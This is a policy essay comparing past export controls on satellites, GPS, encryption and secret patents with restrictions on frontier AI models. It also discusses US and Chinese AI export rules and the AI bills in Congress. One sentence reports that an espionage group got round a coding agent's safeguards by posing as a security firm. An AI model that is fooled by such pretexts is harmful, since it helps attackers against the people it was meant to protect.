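| Emergency halt | Shutter control, never formally used | The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models |

The executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for early government access to frontier models. This combines a delay with an older idea, since PDD-23 already made satellite companies send their pictures in a format the government could use. Officials can use early access to test a model, repair their own systems and start drafting a restriction before the model is released, but access alone doesn't restrict anything. Satellite licences also came with a power to halt distribution. Without a similar power over AI models, an agency that finds something alarming in an unreleased model has to persuade the developer to wait. The satellite companies' behaviour suggests that the government can have a lot of influence as a large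 customer.

Project Glasswing is the clearest case of limiting access to approved customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave vetted organisations that maintain important software a preview of a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair the flaws first. The government applied the same principle on 26 June 2026, when it exempted trusted partners in its order on two later Anthropic models.

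Choosing which customers to approve is difficult. A short list reduces the risk of leaks, but it excludes hospitals and small foreign water companies whose software is just as vulnerable. Those organisations benefit only if an approved customer fixes the products they use and they install the fix. The approved customers for satellite images were mostly armies and agencies that wanted the information for themselves. Most of the benefit of a model that finds software flaws comes when approved customers publish fixes, so a good list favours organisations whose software many others use. An approved foreign customer also risks losing access in a political dispute, as Ukraine did.

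Filtering a model is like blurring an image, in that the public gets a model that refuses to write working attacks, while a verified security company may get one that refuses less. Filtering seems to withhold some capability, since distillation from filtered models may be one reason Kimi K3 did so poorly at writing exploits. But the Chinese group that used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage in 2025 got round the agent's safeguards by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences.

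Governments have not yet bought exclusive use of a frontier model, and the Afghan purchase suggests why they probably won't. Ikonos had a single operator and no commercial equal. For similar exclusivity over a frontier model, a government would have to outbid all of a developer's other customers, then do the same with every competitor that had a similar model.

The June order showed that an emergency halt is possible, but a narrow one is hard to carry out. A satellite company can withhold images of one area, whereas Anthropic ended up shutting out everybody. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to switch off one ability, such as writing exploits, for a fixed number of weeks, which would work only as well as the developer's filters.

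### A finished picture and an unfinished model

These comparisons are useful for choosing a method, but a model, unlike an image, is not a fixed product. A company that sells a picture of an airfield knows what the picture contains, while a developer does not know everything its model can do when it goes on sale. Customers connect the model to new tools, train it further or find better ways to prompt it, so a model that passed its tests in March may do something dangerous in June, even if its weights have not changed. A satellite licence could specify a resolution in centimetres because the camera's sharpness was settled before launch, but a licence for a model would need repeated tests after release.

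Blurring an image to two metres removes details that nobody can recover, but a filter leaves the dangerous ability in the model, where anyone who finds the right wording or steals the weights can use it. To get the same protection as blurring, a developer would have to train a model that never had the ability, and a model that knows nothing about software flaws would be a poor programmer.

Delay also helps for a different reason. A picture of a ship goes out of date by itself, but an AI model's ability to break into an old web server is just as dangerous after two weeks unless somebody has repaired the server. Delaying a release without a repair programme only postpones the danger. This makes Glasswing a better design than a plain waiting period, and it means that officials should set the length of a delay by how fast defenders can install repairs.

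A satellite company can sort pictures by place, but an AI filter has no such simple way to sort requests. The maker of a piece of software and an attacker may use identical words to ask for the flaws in it. The developer has to use a filter that guesses intent from the account, its history and the surrounding conversation, or check who the customer is. That pushes AI companies towards offering the most dangerous capabilities only to approved customers, even when they would prefer to sell one product to everyone.

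A hosted model is easier to control than satellite images in one respect, because a developer that discovers a mistake can tighten the filter or withdraw the model the same day, while a satellite company can't take back a picture it has delivered. PDD-23 required satellite companies to keep a year's record of where they had pointed their cameras. A similar rule for models would give officials records to examine before they decide that a partial limit has failed.

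## Count what the restriction costs your own side

Even narrow limits cost their author something. American image companies lost customers to Europe over the 2026 blackout, and in the 1990s software companies argued for years about how many billions the encryption rules had cost them. Lost sales are the easiest cost to publicise and often not the most serious one. A restriction can weaken the country that imposes it in four ways, and each would leave its own kind of evidence:

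- Lost sales can reduce research, if exports were paying for it. Research spending and new products should then fall first at the companies that exported most.
- Buyers can build a substitute. To blame the restriction, one needs a programme that a government or company approved or enlarged after the restriction began, and that went on to win orders.
- Laboratories can lose foreign researchers. Visa and payroll records would show who left and where they went.
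- Secrecy can keep other inventors from building on a discovery. The evidence is a gap in later patents and papers, which is hard to see because nobody publishes work that never happened.

### The crash of Intelsat 708

*Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (2019) recounts how a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built communications satellite, Intelsat 708, tilted and crashed just after lift-off on 15 February 1996. Insurers wanted an outside opinion before covering another launch. Engineers from Loral, which had built the satellite, and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation, disputed its findings, and named two other possible causes. The Pentagon concluded that their advice had very likely led China to the true fault, and that the companies had provided a defence service without a licence. Space rockets and long-range missiles need similar guidance systems,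 so the advice may have had military value. Loral agreed to a $14 million fine in 2002, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

Control of satellites had already moved between departments several times. The State Department licensed them as munitions until 1992, and in 1996 President Clinton moved commercial communications satellites to the Commerce Department. According to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, each launch on a Chinese rocket after 1990 also needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards stayed with the satellite until lift-off. After the Loral and Hughes affair, Congress put commercial satellites and all their parts back on the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the President's power to remove them. David Garner, a retired Air Force officer who helped draft the law, later said the drafters had meant to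 cover only big satellites, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

The companies had broken an existing rule by giving advice about a rocket. Congress responded by controlling every bolt modified for a satellite, including those exported to Canada.

An American manufacturer now needed State Department approval before it could discuss technical details with a customer, insure a satellite in London or ask a foreign ground station for help. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), based on a compulsory survey answered by 202 companies and business units, found that the average wait for approval of such discussions rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Officials refused about one application in a hundred, yet the companies reported losing $2.35 billion of sales in those four years, mainly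 because of delays. The lost sales equalled about 1 percent of the industry's revenue but about 17 percent of the companies' actual foreign sales.

### What the market-share figures show

Critics of the law usually cite the fall in the American share of the satellite market. Estimates of its size depend heavily on who measured it and how. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* and Mowry's trade magazine column *A Strangled Industry* (2000) give much steeper declines than the Air Force study.

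| Measure of the American share | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from making satellites (Air Force Research Laboratory) | 63% in 1996–98 | 42% in 2002–06 | 21 points |
| All commercial communications satellites launched (same) | 84% in 1994–98 | 65% in 2002–06 | 19 points |
| Geostationary ones only (same) | 72% in 1994–98 | 62% in 2002–06 | 10 points |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing (The Space Review) | 83% before 1999 | 50% by about 2005 | 33 points |
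| Geostationary contracts (Mowry) | 75% in 1995–99 | 38% in January–July 2000 | 37 points |

Mowry's figure is weak evidence because it covers only seven months of orders, and a handful of contracts can move the share by many points. The count of all satellites overstates the fall because American companies built large fleets of small, low-orbit satellites for Iridium and Globalstar in the late 1990s, which inflated the American share just before the law changed. Leaving out low-orbit satellites roughly halves the fall.

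The slump in satellite orders from telephone and internet companies after 2000, which some people blame for the American decline, would not have changed market shares if it had hit every manufacturer equally. World revenue from making satellites, including government ones, averaged about $10.4 billion a year in 1996–98 and $10.2 billion in 2002–06, while American revenue fell by more than a third. The slump could explain the lower American share only if it hit the Americans' customers harder than the Europeans', which is possible because the low-orbit fleets were an American business.

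European growth is a better rival explanation, and the dates support it. Manufacturers book revenue when a satellite launches, 20 to 30 months after the order, so customers had placed nearly all the orders for 1999 and 2000 launches under the old rules. Yet the American share of revenue had already fallen to 52 percent in 1999–2001, and the share of geostationary launches to 66 percent. About half of the total decline therefore came too early for the law to have caused much of it. The rest is four points of geostationary launch share or ten points of revenue share, and European governments' direct investment in their own manufacturers must account for some of that.

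American companies lost specific orders because of the law. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American controls after 1999 and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli companies instead. In 2003 Arabsat left its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, for the European company Astrium, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada made a similar choice. American companies also decided not to bid for three to six other contracts. The Space Review estimated the total loss by early 2006 at $2.5 billion to $6 billion.

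A much larger figure became the standard one. Breaking Defense reported an estimate by the Aerospace Industries Association, a lobby group, that the United States lost $21 billion of satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, and about 9,000 jobs a year. In a world market of about $10 billion a year, that is about 19 percentage points of market share over the eleven years. If the estimate were right, European competition and the end of the low-orbit fleets would explain almost none of the decline in the American share.

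### Research, and satellites without American parts

The evidence that lost sales reduced research is weaker than the industry suggested. Exports made up only 6 to 10.5 percent of the American space industry's sales in 2003–06, and its research spending grew by about 8 percent a year. But American manufacturers introduced no new basic satellite design after 1999, while European manufacturers introduced three in five years and had a fourth in development. European subsidies could also explain much of this difference.

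Small suppliers probably suffered most. Compliance cost the smallest companies almost 8 percent of their foreign sales, compared with about 1 percent for the largest. The Aerospace Industries Association, endorsing a 2008 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that smaller suppliers produce much of the innovation and need exports to help pay for it. James Lewis, in a CEPA article, says some of these suppliers left the satellite business after the European Union subsidised replacements, though he gives no numbers. The Air Force study describes one such replacement, a European star tracker (an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars), whose designers swapped American components for French ones.

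The best-known substitute was a complete satellite that the French company Alcatel announced in the early 2000s. Alcatel called it "ITAR-free", after the munitions rules (the International Traffic in Arms Regulations), and customers could launch it from China. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. The company later became Thales Alenia Space, and about half a dozen of its ITAR-free satellites and payloads flew on Chinese rockets.

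Thales had claimed that some versions of its satellite design were free of American export restrictions, but some of these satellites contained American parts. SpaceNews reported that the American company Aeroflex had shipped 100 custom-made, radiation-resistant chips for the design between 2001 and 2003, and that the satellites were then launched from China. Aeroflex said it had believed the chips were not subject to the munitions rules. In 2013 American rules stopped Thales from sending a satellite for Turkmenistan to China for launch, and it booked a SpaceX rocket instead. Thales also dropped its claim about the design, and SpaceNews reported that it had no plans to replace its American suppliers.

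The American controls therefore reached further than the French advertising implied, and the most famous substitute lasted about a decade. China's own substitute, a large communications satellite called the DFH-4, lasted longer, and China sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela.

### The 2012 review

The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), which Congress requested in 2009, concluded that ordinary communications satellites, and imaging satellites below certain performance levels, were not critical to national security. It also found that keeping them on the munitions list put American manufacturers at a disadvantage while giving "no noticeable benefit to national security". Other countries sold equivalents with fewer conditions. The controls also left American officials less informed, because a country that avoids American parts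 does not tell Washington what it is building.

The same review found that a country with little experience in space could use these satellites for basic military communications or to jam other satellites. It therefore recommended ordinary dual-use controls, with looser treatment for allies. It also recommended keeping help with foreign launches, the activity that had caused the trouble in 1996, on the munitions list.

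The law also required monitoring of the wrong things. The US government had to monitor low-risk steps, and the manufacturer had to pay for guarding a special table in Russia even after workers had taken the satellite off it. But the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to modify a Russian engine for an American rocket.

In January 2013 Congress gave the President back the power to move satellites off the munitions list, and most commercial ones moved to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Exports to China remained banned. The restriction had lasted fifteen years. Congress didn't request the Pentagon's assessment until the eleventh year, and the Pentagon completed it in less than three years.

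### Blurred GPS signals

American officials also worried about who might use the Global Positioning System (GPS), the Pentagon's navigation satellites. A GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing the signal, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond puts the distance off by 30 metres. From 1990 the Pentagon added small timing errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. Civilians could then find their position only to within about 100 metres, while military receivers used a separate encrypted signal.

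The restriction was easy to get round. A receiver at a known location could measure the GPS error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard ran a network that did this for ships. During the Gulf War the Pentagon turned the errors off because its own troops were using civilian receivers. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight.

Judging by the dates, the blurred GPS signal played at most a small part in China's and Europe's decisions to build rival systems, BeiDou and Galileo. China approved BeiDou in 1994 and launched its first two satellites in late 2000. Chinese officers have since said that they lost the GPS signal during missile tests near Taiwan in 1996. Their account is unconfirmed, and the programme was already two years old by then. The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, and European ministers gave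 the final go-ahead in March 2002, almost two years after the blurring stopped.

Besides better accuracy, European governments wanted a share of the equipment market and a signal that a foreign army could not turn off. If accuracy had been their main reason for building Galileo, the project would probably have ended in 2000. Clinton's announcement that year did not remove the worry about dependence, since it mentioned that the United States could still deny GPS to a particular region. The ability to withdraw a service can therefore drive buyers to build their own long after any restriction has ended.

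### Secret patents in the Second World War

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) provides the best measurement of what a country loses through secrecy. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret, and the applicant could not appeal. It issued more than 11,000 orders, about one for every 25 applications, on inventions that included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Most stayed in force until 30 November 1945, when the office cancelled nearly all that remained.

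Gross studied how the length of secrecy affected later citations. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with others would mislead. But secrecy ended for all of them at the same time, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for a few months. He compared the later citations of each with those of ordinary patents from the same year and field.

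Among companies without government wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The difference came from citations by inventions filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up work, which inventors eventually made up for.

Companies also moved away from the affected fields. Gross estimates that a company whose patent applications in a field were all secret would be about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than one with almost none secret, and about 25 points less likely in 1956–60. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, the gap in 1946–50 was 67 points. Large companies and government contractors showed no clear effect. Some companies may have kept inventing without patenting, but he thinks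 large companies would have reacted more if that explained the drop.

The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Gross traced 1,143 new technical words from wartime patent titles through later patents and books. Words from secret patents became noticeably more common only from 1945. The orders also kept products off the market. New chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, while about a tenth of the other new terms appeared there.

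Nobody knows how much all this harmed the country as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing fast before the war and kept growing after it, so the total damage may have been small. But a government that imposed secrecy on AI training methods should expect to hurt small companies most, unless it also became their customer.

### What restrictions on frontier AI could cost

American AI laboratories depend more on foreign talent than satellite makers did. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. It also reports that as much as 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that banning foreign nationals,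 as the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models did, locks most of these engineers out of their own products.

That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or hold green cards, and export law treats neither as foreign. For the others, the satellite industry's experience suggests how employers would respond. A satellite company that hired a foreign engineer for controlled work needed a licence, a security plan, changes to its building and computer network, and an escort. One large company told the Air Force survey that after several such experiences it no longer hired foreign nationals. The June order lasted under three weeks, too short to change much hiring. Departures to foreign laboratories over the following year or two would be better evidence than anything staff said at the time.

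Foreign customers matter too. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of its models came from outside the United States. That isn't a measure of foreign revenue, because businesses pay much more than consumers. AI companies also fund research partly with investors' money, but investors presumably count on foreign sales, so a lasting restriction could reduce research funding before it reduced revenue.

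Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that customers are already leaving. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. They say none of this was coincidence. The advertising may well have responded to the order, but models take much longer than a few days to train, so these must have been nearly ready when it was issued.

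They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. The rise began in late 2024, long before the order, and developers who use OpenRouter are probably quicker than most to switch to a cheaper model. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also built national models on Qwen before June.

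The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) likewise predicts that countries will turn to Chinese AI. Neither article names a customer that cancelled an American contract because of the order, but both appeared within three weeks of it, too soon for large organisations to have changed suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August, document actual harm to businesses and government users in allied countries, who lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

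As with Galileo, allied spending on domestic AI should count as a response to a restriction only if the dates fit. Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing power in December 2024, and the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025. Both came before the events of June 2026, so neither can be a response to them. Only later spending, beyond what governments were already planning, could be.

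Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries could train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They think these countries can control the running of models, the data and the rules for use, and recommend that governments also negotiate guarantees of access. A country needs open weights to run its own copy of a model, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. When the United States restricted satellite exports, most of the lost orders went to allies in Europe. If it restricts models, users may turn to China, its main rival, which would gain more influence than money because the models are free to download.

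### When the loss is worth bearing

Restrictions can still be right despite all these drawbacks. The United States kept its atomic patents secret after 1945 regardless of the effect on follow-up research. Even the Stimson Center's article, which opposes restricting access as a long-term policy, accepts that temporarily limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos may have been the right choice.

A rough comparison shows when this holds. Let *p* be the chance that someone uses the model for a serious attack within a year, *D* the damage, *r* the fraction of that chance that the restriction removes, and *C* what the restriction costs the country over the same year. The restriction is worth its cost if

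*p* × *r* × *D* > *C*

Suppose the chance of an attack is 2 percent and the restriction costs $5 billion. These numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on:

| Damage from the attack | Expected benefit if the restriction removes half the risk | Expected benefit if it removes a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
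| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |

The restriction isn't worth its cost if the attack would do $10 billion in damage, but it is for a $10 trillion attack, even if it removes only a twentieth of the risk. At $1 trillion, the answer depends on the fraction of the risk it removes, *r*, which people who argue from the size of the danger tend to leave out. That fraction shrinks as rivals catch up, so a restriction that was worth its cost in its first month may not be by its seventh. If the restriction also shuts out the people who repair software, *r* could even be negative, meaning that the restriction adds to the risk.

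The cost can also outlast the restriction. Galileo and BeiDou continued after the GPS signal improved, so an official should add to *C* the future cost of any substitute she expects a ban to bring about. Restricting ordinary communications satellites was not worth the cost at any plausible level of danger, because European suppliers had reduced *r* almost to zero.

Nobody can estimate *p* for a new model with much confidence, but an official can work backwards from the restriction's cost. If it costs $5 billion and removes a twentieth of the risk, it is justified only if a $1 trillion attack is at least 10 percent likely within the year. She can ask the specialists who want the restriction whether they believe that, and record their answer with the date.

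## Write a rule that can be checked, corrected and ended

Once an official has recorded which danger justifies a restriction and how likely she thinks that danger is, she has drafted the rule's first provision. Earlier officials often left it out. For example, officials couldn't explain the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers, so they couldn't have said when the reason for it no longer applied.

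The earlier cases suggest that a rule needs seven provisions. Officials left out six of them, or wrote them badly, with these results:

| Provision | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A stated danger | Experts filled the Militarily Critical Technologies List without agreeing on what "militarily critical" meant, and licensing officials found it too broad to use |
| A measurable scope | Until 1991, supercomputer makers couldn't read the rules that decided their sales |
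| Exclusions | In 1999 Congress put every modified satellite part on the munitions list, including parts for Canada |
| A named decision-maker | In 2026 Planet withheld pictures of Iran at the government's request, and its customers had no order to challenge |
| An appeal | Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish his program from officials who had no firm deadline and no proper review by a court |
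| A review date | The main computer threshold stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for four years, then had to rise 27-fold in two |

The seventh provision is a way to end the rule, and legislatures are bad at providing one. President Clinton wanted to end the computer controls in January 2001 but kept them because the 1998 defence act required it. Commercial satellites stayed on the munitions list for fifteen years because Congress had taken away the President's power to remove them. When Congress asked the Pentagon about the listing, it found no noticeable benefit to security.

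An expiry date does more than a review date, which only obliges somebody to look at the rule again. With an expiry date, the restriction ends unless somebody makes a case for keeping it. The extra conditions on the most advanced imaging satellites have worked this way since 2020.

Expiry dates can also turn into a formality. The main American export-control statute lapsed in 2001, and for the next seventeen years presidents kept its regulations in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every August. Secrecy orders on patents now last at most a year, and inventors can appeal and claim compensation, which they couldn't do in 1940. Yet agencies renew most of the orders, and more than 5,000 have been in force in each recent year. Renewal probably needs to require more than a signed form, such as new evidence each time.

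### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first American rule written for frontier models had several of these provisions and still failed. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups:

- Buyers in eighteen allied places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could get advanced chips with few limits.
- China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, along with Macau, could expect refusal.
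- About 120 remaining countries had caps, of roughly 50,000 H100s each until the end of 2027, with ways for trusted data-centre operators to get more.

The rule required a licence for closed model weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted any model less powerful than the best open-weight model. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control without any official having to act, a feature that US thresholds for computers never had.

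The country groups caused the trouble. Ten members of the European Union were in the first group and seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, were in the second, although all share a single market. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule, arguing that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were also in the second group. A government in that group could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, but the rule didn't say how a country could move into the first group, so governments took the cap as a judgment on their countries.

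BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. But the text stayed in the federal regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it in its rule on rented chips.

In the meantime, companies' lawyers had to advise on a regulation that was still law but that the government had said it would not enforce. Officials can withdraw such a statement without notice. This seems to have done little harm here, because the department kept its word, but a customer making ten-year plans for a data centre would want the regulation repealed.

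The replacement names five countries, whereas the earlier rule required a licence for almost the whole world. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The replacement took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

Its stated dangers are much less precise. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". With a list that long, it is hard to imagine what finding would show that the danger had passed. Naming just one of the five, and tying it to an amount of computing power and a particular country, would have been more useful to whoever reviews the rule.

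### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry also proposed restrictions. They invited comments on adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 are AI technologies, in four areas: large models, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves), computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power.

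The draft bans some AI exports outright, according to Rong (荣, 2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine. The ban covers models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. It also covers software that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code, while AI that helps find software flaws needs only a licence. An official may struggle to apply that distinction, since a strong general model can do both.

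A large model's core technology needs a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category, need a licence whatever their size.

The ranking test stays up to date because it covers at most ten models, and a model drops out when others overtake it. But a model that falls to fifteenth place still needs a licence if it has 2 trillion parameters, because meeting one test is enough. The two fixed numbers therefore keep the largest models under licence after they leave the top ten, and they will catch more ordinary models each year. Somebody also has to choose which league table to use for the ranking, since the ten best models at hacking may not be the ten best at mathematics.

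Rong applies the tests to actual models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft would make little difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 because their developers have already published the weights, and the announcement excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the draft would cover it.

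Most ordinary business falls outside the draft too. The ministry's spokesperson, in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface doesn't receive the technology, and neither does one who runs a small version on a phone. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines counts as an export. If the Chinese company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad, the licence is automatic.

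Publishing a restricted model will also be licensed automatically. In July, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) described China as moving towards requiring its most capable models to stay closed. The October draft instead makes publishing a model to the whole world easier than licensing an unpublished one to a single company in Jakarta. The Biden rule had the same oddity, but here it may be deliberate, because Beijing wants foreigners to build on Chinese open models and the spokesperson promised support for open source.

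What Beijing mainly seems to want to stop is the sale of whole companies. Manus, a Chinese agent developer, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The Chinese government prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and the deal was off by August. Rong thinks the case pushed the government towards the new controls. This fits the duty to register, which took effect on the day of the announcement. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register before it:

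- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad
- licenses it for use abroad
- passes into foreign ownership or control
- does anything else the ministry specifies by notice.

It must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. Exports that have begun but are unfinished also count, so a company cannot avoid the rule by rushing to sign.

This order of steps is worth copying. Announcing restrictions in advance invites a rush, as when Chinese buyers stockpiled Dutch lithography machines. Registration is a small burden for companies, prevents most of that rush and lets officials see what companies export before setting the final limits. The first registrations also went quickly. Within a week, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with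 open-source releases and foreign licences. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) adds that neither company immediately answered requests for comment, so the only evidence that the system runs smoothly comes from the government's side.

Comments closed on 15 November. The announcement gives no date for the final catalogue, so the "temporary" duty has no end date. The ministry can also widen the duty by notice. In a question-and-answer published by CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), the spokesperson promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but gave no timetable. The announcement's main text doesn't mention an appeal for a company that can't get a licence. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials changed the draft's limits over several months as companies raised concerns, and two lawyers who took part now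 mostly want clearer instructions.

The ministry says the proposal is not aimed at any particular country, though AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's rivalry with the United States. The draft avoids ranking countries, so it did not meet the objections that the American rule met in Warsaw and Lisbon. The one exception is that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes, get easier terms.

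### Who could block a model under the bills in Congress

The American and Chinese rules both restrict exports. Congress has been considering a broader power to block a dangerous model's release to anyone, including Americans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

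The three proposals differ mostly in what happens before anyone objects to a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could block a model, but unless the regulator published its own standards, developers would have trouble knowing in advance what would get a model blocked. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these provisions would take effect eighteen months after the bill became law.

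Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

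The burden of proof matters more here than the choice of regulator. The strongest models of July 2026 usually completed the 32-step simulated network attack. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could hold such a model back while it investigated the results. Under Anthropic's bill, government lawyers would have to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent. A test score shows only what a model can do, so they would probably lose unless they also had intelligence about a planned attack.

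The two rules make opposite mistakes easy. An agency that must approve every release can block a harmless model by being slow, without ever issuing a refusal. Computer exporters in 1998 often gave up without being refused. A deadline would help, after which the model could go on sale unless the regulator had given written reasons for blocking it. A requirement to prove imminent catastrophe protects a developer from a vague or vindictive order, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in that protection four months after the Commerce Department's order on two of its models. But the requirement leaves the government powerless against the most likely harm from a hacking model, many moderate attacks over several months. A middle standard, such as substantial evidence that the model adds a specific dangerous ability that rivals can't get elsewhere, would require officials to answer the questions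 about tasks and suppliers before they act.

A court also needs jurisdiction. The 2018 export-control act exempts the department's decisions from the ordinary procedures for federal agencies, including the usual judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. A company can appeal a licence refusal within the department, to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, the bureau that refused it. There is no sign in the satellite or encryption cases that officials often reverse themselves on such appeals.

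### A control that lasts a year

Export law already has a category for technology that is too new to be on the control lists. BIS created it in 2012 and calls it 0Y521, where Y stands for a letter that marks the item as equipment, test gear, materials, software or technology. BIS can put an item in it if the Defense and State departments agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that there are foreign-policy reasons to control it. Exporters then need a licence for every country except Canada, and officials decide each application separately.

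The listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the government has asked its partners in an international control group to restrict the item as well. After three years, only the Under Secretary can extend it, by formally deciding that an extension serves national security or foreign policy. If nobody extends the listing, the item drops to the lowest category, where most sales need no licence.

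In January 2020 BIS used 0Y521 to control software that trains a neural network to find objects such as vehicles or houses in satellite pictures. The control applied only to software that had all four features listed in the notice, so a small company could read the notice and tell whether its software was covered. BIS renewed the control in 2021 and 2022.

The 0Y521 category has most of the seven provisions, including a published scope, named departments and expiry by default. Its best feature is the condition on renewals, which makes Washington find out whether other suppliers will join. The unilateral computer and satellite controls were weak because other suppliers did not. The category would work badly for frontier AI, however. A year is too long, because open-weight models catch up at hacking sooner than that. The category also controls items that are transferred, such as a file of weights,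 so it may not cover hosted access.

### Speed and secrecy

Officials have good reasons to act before they consult anybody. A slow rule may take effect only after the rival has caught up, and advance notice sets off a rush to buy. Explaining exactly how someone got round a model's safeguards gives others instructions for doing the same, and explaining how officials learned of a planned attack could expose an informant. Companies also tell the government things in confidence that they would never put in a public comment. An order by letter avoids all these problems.

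Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that without a law on AI the government is left with "ad hoc legal contortions" such as stretched export controls. He thinks this exposes companies to unpredictable policymakers, with hardly any limit on how far the state can intervene. MacCarthy argues that Washington would have trouble persuading other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight" for undisclosed reasons.

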